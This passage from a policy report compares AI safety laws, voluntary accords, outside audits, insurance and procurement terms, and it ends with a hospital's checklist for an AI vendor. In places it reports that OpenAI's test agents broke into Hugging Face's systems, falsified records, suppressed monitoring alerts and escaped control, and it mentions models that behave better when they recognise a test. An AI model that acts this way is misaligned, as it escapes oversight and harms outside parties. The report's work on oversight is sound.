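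Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Zvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contracting, which is less of a problem if nobody mistakes it for an audit. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

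The Gujarat reform changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, but METR's policy covers only payment. OpenAI still chose its four assessors, and no second team checks their findings.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI says the November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "we agreed to independent assessments ...", according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Zvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentions the Accord but not Altman's September pledge. The Accord commits OpenAI to much less. Four assessors with limited access fall short of the pledge, but could plausibly satisfy the Accord's commitment to work with an outside evaluator.

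Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. It sets out several layers of protection, including a company's internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Each layer is meant to catch problems that the others miss. If engineers overlook a fault in a monitor, an auditor may find it, and the board committee can ask why nobody has fixed it. However, the company runs the internal controls, hires the auditor and appoints the committee, so a determined chief executive could weaken all three at once.

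The document is also loosely worded, using "believe" and "should" where a law would use "must". A company that believes it should have an outside auditor but doesn't appoint one has arguably not broken its promise. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

One way to judge such an agreement is to ask whether it is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable:

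- An effective agreement would reduce harm if companies followed it. This one might, since outside evaluators have already found faults that developers missed. But it would do little if a company could satisfy it with a brief review of harmless systems.
- An agreement is verifiable if outsiders can establish whether a company has complied. They can check whether a company has named an evaluator. They can't easily check whether the evaluator saw enough, unless it has the kind of right to describe its limits that Apollo negotiated.
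- Monitoring means checking compliance over time, as models and staff change. Assessments lasting six weeks or four months leave gaps, and the Hugging Face break-in took place during internal testing that no outsider was watching.
- Enforcement requires a consequence for breach. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, but an overseer without legal powers could only ask, criticise or threaten to support a law.

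Better standards could help with the first two. If developers agreed on the minimum access an evaluator needs, people would notice when a company called a short visit an embedded assessment. But OpenAI hopes to shape good practice through its own pilots, which suggests that developers might write the standards themselves. They would then have reasons to set the minimum low, and evaluators, governments and customers would need enough votes to prevent this. Even a demanding standard would bind only the companies that adopted it, and the Accord has no enforceable rule against a signatory barring its auditor the day before a major release.

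## What AI laws require and how far they depend on outside research

Unlike the White House Accord, a law can punish a developer for turning its auditor away. But most of the AI laws passed so far don't require an auditor, and none of the US state laws on frontier developers requires a model to pass a safety test before release. They mainly require developers to write and publish a plan for managing the worst risks, and to follow it.

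### Publishing a plan or passing a test

A city could make every restaurant publish its own kitchen rules, or it could make every restaurant keep its fridges below 5°C. Under the first law, an inspector can punish a restaurant that breaks its own rules, but a restaurant with lax rules can easily follow them. Under the second, every restaurant has to meet the same limit, but the law only works if inspectors have reliable thermometers.

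The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is mostly a law of the first kind. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and what it does next, but the developer chooses its own thresholds.

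Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its own plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas a company that breaks an ordinary voluntary commitment may face only embarrassment. However, the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the law did not require the company to keep that pledge.

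The plan must also describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. By the time of each release, the developer must publish a report stating how far outsiders were involved. A developer that used no outsiders could apparently comply by saying so.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a testing requirement. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate the models with up-to-date methods and reduce the risks they find. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but the Act doesn't set a score that a model must reach.

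The EU's Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or they search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one. If they can't find an evaluator, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

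Illinois went further on outside checks by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It had passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, and could confirm that Alder had run every test in its plan without asking whether those were the right tests. Such an audit could still be useful. OpenAI had a monitoring system but did not use it in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's plan had promised monitoring for those tests, an auditor might have noticed the omission.

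The developer hires the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. Illinois prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer still chooses whom to hire each year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it does not require an independent audit. It also lacks whistleblower protections, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

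Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that new California laws create a process for validating these auditors. California doesn't require developers to use an auditor, so the process may mainly help developers in Illinois, who will need to find a competent one.

The table compares the main laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress.

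| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | Similar to California | Frontier developers in three tiers by size |
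| What they must test or disclose | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a plan, summarise risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California, plus audit results | Reports and incidents for all; plans and risk assessments for larger developers |
| Must an outsider check? | Under the Code, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, every year | Yes, for larger developers; the largest also need a licensed verifier |
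| Who pays the outsider? | The developer arranges the evaluation | No outsider required | No outsider required | The developer | The developer hires the verifier |
| What is published | Summaries where needed to manage the risk | Plan and results, with redactions | Plan, with redactions | Plan, results and audit findings, with redactions | Plan, reports and quarterly assessments of internal use |
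| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Government could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Start | August 2025 for new models; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 | Not yet law |

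The penalties differ greatly for a large company. OpenAI was taking in $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue is $600 million. Legislators cut California's limit from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a reportable incident

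According to the same analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause harm. As a result, the law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the break-in. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

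California could argue that the fourth definition applied because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that small, easily spotted falsifications didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators could have avoided this argument, without any new science, by writing a definition that included serious unauthorised access to another company's systems.

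### How a broken promise becomes a deception case

US consumer law offers another way to hold developers to what they say. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. States have similar laws. If Alder tells customers that it monitors all of its agents but has switched off monitoring for half of them, a state attorney general could sue even if the state had no AI law.

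California made this kind of argument when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The company had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

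The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, but the state has to persuade a court to treat AI testing as a public nuisance.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state's allegations were unproven when it filed the suit.

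California's suit against OpenAI could achieve two things that voluntary research cannot. A judge could order better monitoring, and gathering evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened, according to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor cited in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. A court can resolve such a dispute by ordering a company to hand over documents, though a settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence private.

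The deception route has a serious gap because it works best against companies that make specific promises. If Birch says nothing about monitoring, it has made no false statement about it. A company can also use vague words, such as the Accord's "believe" and "should", which would make deception much harder for a prosecutor to prove than a promise to monitor every agent would. And a company that sincerely makes a promise, then openly drops it, may not have deceived anyone. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

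The fines may also be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about 10 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted every misleading statement, the total could be much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

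The suit may discourage openness. According to the Associated Press, the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and on research the company published a month later about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should promise and publish less. A compulsory reporting rule would remove that choice, at least for the incidents it covered.

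### Other enforcement

Most of the other state suits against OpenAI concern harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its consumer law and on several other legal grounds, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued over alleged harm to minors (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). States can therefore act without a special AI law, but they brought these suits only after people had allegedly been hurt.

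The Hugging Face break-in has prompted further inquiries. Detrow and Myrow report that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act without having to show that anyone was deceived. It can request documents and fine a developer whose answers are incomplete or misleading. It can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

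### The federal bill and the fight over state laws

The US has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies may find it hard to refuse a request from the White House. In that case the system would not be voluntary in practice, and companies would lack the published rules that a law provides. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said in July that the administration now had "a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI".

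Congress has a bill that would create binding duties. A draft published in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have required audits every six months and fined companies up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

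The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, would override less state law. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the bill would block state laws on transparency, outside audits, independent verification and incident reporting. In return, larger developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Among federal officials, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

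Critics pointed out that the bill would override the state laws before the federal system was ready. If the Commerce Department then took two years to license verifiers, Illinois would lose its audits and have no replacement in the meantime. A federal law can therefore leave a gap in protection even if its final requirements are stronger than the states'.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won majorities in both houses in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.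 If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members are seated in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt through a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 the president instead ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Courts could still weaken the state laws. SpaceXAI is challenging a California AI law, and Transformer warns that the company's arguments could affect other transparency laws.

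### How voluntary methods became legal duties

Legislators took the idea of a published safety plan from the companies, which had already worked out what one could contain. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature notes that such plans were already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law requires every large developer to publish a plan and sets penalties for violations.

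Outside assessment was also voluntary at first. METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before Illinois required audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from relying on developers' own documents to checking them independently. This history supports the view that voluntary work prepares for law, but it also shows why legislators did not consider voluntary assessment sufficient.

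SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", so if that consensus were weak, the state could enforce little beyond what companies already wanted to do. Companies may also struggle to agree on demanding standards. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. Companies would have less to fear from such suits if they were following a standard set by law.

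### The case against binding tests now

The laws have mostly avoided pass marks, and there are good reasons for this, mainly that nobody has a reliable test for many of the dangers legislators care about. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 20% of safe ones. The regulator would block 4 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. The fifth dangerous model would go on sale with an official pass, and its customers might take fewer precautions than if there were no test.

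Good evaluators are also scarce. The EU Code makes an exception for developers that can't find one, which suggests its drafters expected a shortage. If every large developer suddenly needed a test before each release, the few experienced groups would have to rush their work or turn developers away, leaving the job to less capable firms.

Regulators also have too few experts. Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would have overseen the new federal rules with $300 million over three years. The center's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. An office without technical staff would have to accept an evaluator's conclusion about whether a model had passed.

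A test or threshold may also be out of date soon after it becomes law. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with a quarter as much computing, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. Legislators could lower the threshold, but then the law might cover small companies using older methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers that can improve their methods without a new law, because it argues that governments can't solve this problem with rules that never change, however well written.

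### Updating the rules and building up the evaluators

Legislators can write a duty that changes with the science. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year in light of new research and international standards, but the department can only recommend changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, while the final law leaves this to the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself. This makes the rule quicker to update, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the Commission after the law has passed.

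The FRONTIER Act would require developers to reduce catastrophic risk adequately but let verifiers choose how to check, so the methods could change while the goal stayed the same. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom presents this flexibility as a way to keep up with the science, and it does answer the objection about outdated tests.

It is less convincing on independence, because competing verifiers may win business by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence would discourage this only if the government could tell which verifiers were lenient. Catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier might work for years before a catastrophe exposed its mistakes. The government would need its own experts to recheck a sample of the verifiers' work.

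A legal duty can also create a supply of evaluators. Illinois left about a year and a half between passing its law and the start of audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes this as time for developers and auditors to build the necessary expertise. An audit firm can hire and train people more confidently if it knows every large developer will need an audit in 2028. Gujarat's audit rule supported dozens of firms, although many of them filed false reports. A legal duty may therefore solve the shortage of evaluators faster than it ensures their independence.

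Most of the objections to early tests don't apply to duties to report incidents or admit auditors, which need much less science. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model without routinely testing every release, but only if the danger were imminent, and officials might not have convincing evidence of that until very late. Fathom wants the bill to let the government make companies fix weaknesses earlier. That would work only if developers' reports were detailed enough to reveal those weaknesses and the government had people who could understand them.

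## How governments and customers can demand proof

Most AI laws let developers decide what counts as safe enough, but customers can refuse to buy until they see better evidence. Suppose a hospital group is considering an AI agent from Alder, the invented developer that funded a university's work on monitoring. The agent would need access to medical records to read patients' messages, book appointments and draft referral letters. When the group asks whether the agent is safe, the salesperson replies that Alder funds alignment research.

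That answer may be true, but it describes Alder's spending, not the product the hospital asked about. Alder may not have installed the university's monitor on this agent or measured how well it works on it.

### From a research grant to evidence about a product

Adequate proof has six elements:

1. Alder makes a specific claim. Nobody can test "our agent is safe", but an assessor can test "the agent won't send a patient's record outside the hospital, even if a message tells it to".
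2. Somebody runs a test that could show the claim to be false. Here, testers would send messages containing hidden instructions to forward records, and count the leaks. OpenAI also thinks that a useful evaluation report should specify which claim the test can support.
3. The assessor has access to the version the hospital will use, with the same tools and settings. This is harder than it sounds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker one at busy times without telling the evaluator.
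4. Alder can't dismiss the assessor for its findings. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering result.
5. The assessor publishes the result, including what it couldn't check. The letter's signatories would give a company a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
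6. A bad result has a consequence. The hospital might cancel the contract, an insurer might raise its price or a regulator might stop sales.

A research grant supplies none of these by itself, though it can pay for somebody to invent the test.

The number of attacks in the test also matters. If the agent leaks a record in a fraction p of attacks, its chance of getting through n attacks without a leak is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest leak rate that is still plausible after a clean result, roughly 3/n. The leak rate could plausibly be as high as about 14% after 20 attacks without a leak, 3% after 100, and 1% after 300.

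This calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says evaluators should also explain how far their results carry over to other uses.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that evaluators will need access to models' internal workings to deal with this, and that without that access governments may struggle to vet the models they buy.

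### Safety cases, evaluations, audits and certificates

Alder's safety case, its written argument that the agent is safe enough, might rely on three safeguards: the agent ignores instructions in patients' messages, a monitor checks everything the agent sends, and the hospital's network blocks unknown addresses. If each safeguard fails in 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail and records leak in 0.1% of attacks. But if the agent and the monitor use the same model, a message that gets past one may well get past the other. If those two always failed together, records would leak in 1% of attacks. Because Alder writes the safety case itself, the hospital should ask an outsider to look for mistakes such as assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

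Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, proposes that assessors working inside an AI company try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that such evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make to continue safely. Apollo is now assessing the same four at OpenAI, and all of them concern whether a model might subvert its developer. A hospital should care about that, but all four claims could be true of a model that still books a patient into the wrong clinic.

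In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR, an outside evaluator, the same access as employees. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, describes three tiers of outside evaluator. METR, alone in the top tier, can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove certain information, such as sensitive customer data, but METR can tell readers about the removals. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. A customer who hears that outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's models should therefore ask which tier those evaluators were in.

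Even the top tier has limits. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow decades of established practice. Bank examiners also have legal powers, so a bank can't dismiss them.

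Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much they can rely on an audit. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dates in the table in January 2026, and for the top two levels they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can conclude | Feasible from |
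|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | They found no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Already feasible |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Part of the model's workings, test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | The company follows its own policies in the areas they examined | Early to mid-2026 |
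| 3: high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Even subtle errors are unlikely | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus surprise inspections and tests of hardware | The company is not deceiving them about anything important | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. One advantage of level 2 for the hospital is that auditors check whether the model they examined is the one customers get. They also repeat some of the company's own tests. A level 1 audit of Alder's model would give the hospital little information about an agent that combines the model with medical records and an email account.

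Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks. Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in its advice because they work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the AI Underwriting Company, which is in the insurance business. The levels are still useful because they make it harder to present a three-week test as a thorough inspection.

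ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. To become certified, a company shows an outside certifier that it has policies, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. The certifier does not test whether a model leaks records. Alder could follow its procedures, record that 5% of attacks on its agent succeeded, decide that this rate was acceptable and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only some of Alder's offices or products, so the hospital should check what it covers.

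A certificate of this kind can still help by showing that somebody at Alder is responsible for fixing a fault. But its effect may be small. Outside certification of the chemical industry's safety programme had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. A customer also can't simply ask for a certificate that the model itself is safe. In an early account of its work, UK AISI judged the science too young for evaluators to give that assurance.

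### Purchasing rules, contracts and insurance

Governments can demand evidence as customers without passing a law that covers every developer. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the system falls short, they must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A companion memorandum instructs agencies to secure the ability to monitor and evaluate AI they buy through contracts put out to bid from October 2025.

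These duties fall on the agencies, but they also put pressure on sellers, because an agency can't test a system without enough access from the seller. Brundage and colleagues also want purchasing rules to require audits of frontier developers, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Apollo Research recommends that the US defence department and intelligence agencies use their existing testing programmes and flexible contracting powers to check models for scheming.

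Governments can use their purchasing power for any purpose they choose. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to get basic documentation from sellers of large language models, but its main concern was political neutrality. Governments can also change purchasing rules more easily than statutes, so a developer may not expect today's safety conditions to last.

A private buyer can write its own conditions into a contract. The hospital could require Alder to keep records of the agent's actions, let an independent assessor inspect them, and give notice before changing the model. It could also reserve the right to switch the agent off without paying a penalty. US health privacy law gives a contractor up to 60 days to report a breach of patients' records, so the hospital might demand notice within three days. The contract should also cover failures that expose no records, such as the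 agent cancelling an operation by mistake.

The section on liability deserves as much attention, because software companies often cap damages at a year's fees. If the hospital pays $500,000 a year and a leak costs it $5 million, the cap leaves the hospital with $4.5 million of the loss. Alder then has less reason to prevent leaks, however much research it funds.

Insurers are useful allies because they lose money when they misjudge risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how, after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now inspects products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible outside assessments.

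Suppose Alder has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. An insurer would expect to pay $100,000 a year in claims, before costs and profit. If an assessment shows the chance is only 0.4%, the expected payment falls to $40,000, so the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $60,000. An assessment that costs $50,000 would pay for itself within a year. One that costs $200,000 would take more than three years, and by then Alder would probably have replaced the model.

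AI is harder to insure than boilers because the same fault can affect many customers at once. If 100 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, and the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about one loss a year. If all 100 use the same agent and fail together, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge this difficulty and think insurance will work well only if the law makes clear who must pay for harm caused by advanced AI.

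Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. The hospital should check both its own policy and Alder's, because each might assume that the other's insurer would pay. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

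### Who can insist on these terms

A defence ministry or a large cloud company can often get contract terms that a small clinic can't. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue pace of $20 billion a year, a $500,000 hospital contract would equal about 13 minutes of revenue. OpenAI would have little reason to negotiate special audit rights, and the hospital would probably have to accept the standard contract.

Many hospitals will buy from a smaller company that builds its agent on a frontier developer's model. That company needs the sale more than the developer does, so it may agree to generous terms. But it may have no more power over the developer than the hospital does, and it can't promise access to training records it has never seen. The hospital needs to know which of its questions the seller can answer itself and which depend on the developer.

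Customers can gain power by acting together. American hospitals already join purchasing groups to get better prices on supplies, and such a group could also commission an assessment. If 200 hospitals shared a $400,000 assessment, each would pay $2,000. Some would wait for the others to pay and then read the results, unless the group made payment a condition of membership.

Bystanders have no contract to negotiate. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the tests that led to the break-in, and a patient usually has no say in which agent a hospital uses. The hospital may protect patients because it fears lawsuits or cares about them, but it may also accept a risk to them for a lower price. Only the law can give everyone a minimum level of protection, whatever customers agree to. Even the White House Accord says that it may "make sense to codify these steps", according to National Law Review.

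### Who should pay for the checks

An assessor chosen and paid by a developer may worry about losing the next contract, and other business between them can make this worse. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture, which Anthropic pays for embedded evaluation, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture wouldn't qualify as independent under that standard, even if its work is careful.

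Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would change each company's assessor after a set period so that neither came to depend on the other.

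The plan would remove the direct payment, but a company could still leave the fund. The fund's governance could also change. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund as a model of independent management, but its governance changed when the Frontier Model Forum took it over.

A compulsory levy would raise the same money, and companies couldn't opt out. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of auditors. A government could also use general taxation, as Britain does for UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. But taxpayers then pay to check private products, and a government that wants to please the industry can cut the budget.

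| Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, directly | The company | A fee the two negotiate | The assessor may soften its findings to keep the client |
| A pooled fund | The fund | $10 million to $50 million a year from each leading developer | Companies can leave, or gain control of the fund |
| A compulsory levy | A regulator or independent body | Similar, at the same rate | It needs a law, and the regulator may come to depend on the industry's money |
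| The public budget | A government body | £66 million a year for the British institute | Budgets change with politics, and the institute may lack a legal right to access |

A levy with independently assigned assessors looks strongest in theory. It comes closest to the pollution audit reform in Gujarat, where false reports fell sharply, although the researchers there also paid for rechecks. The drug industry's compulsory fees show that a levy can also create dependence, especially if companies negotiate its renewal. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend any one payment model for AI.

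Evaluators will be scarce at first, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. A levy could pay for more evaluators, but training them would take time.

### What the hospital should ask

The hospital can start by asking how Alder's research grant affected the product. If the university's monitor now runs on this agent, and someone has measured how well it works there, the grant is relevant. If Alder has only the laboratory result, the hospital should give the grant no weight.

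Alder might also mention that it has signed the White House Accord. National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or independence and doesn't require companies to publish audits, so a signature wouldn't be sufficient proof either.

When Alder produces an evaluation report, the hospital can compare it with the checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works. A reader needs to know who the auditors were, what they examined, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed their work.

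| Question for Alder | Evidence that would answer it | If Alder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| What do you claim the agent will and won't do in our hospital? | Written claims with numbers for each task | Don't let the agent do that task |
| Which version did the assessor test? | A report that names the version, tools and settings | Assume that nobody has tested this version |
| Who chose and paid the assessor? | The contract terms, including who can end the work and who approves publication | Give less weight to favourable findings |
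| What went wrong in the tests? | A list of failures, what Alder fixed and what the assessor couldn't check | Ask for a summary from an independent expert who has read the full report |
| What happens when you change the model? | Advance notice, new test results and time on the old version | Switch the agent off after each update until the hospital has tested it |
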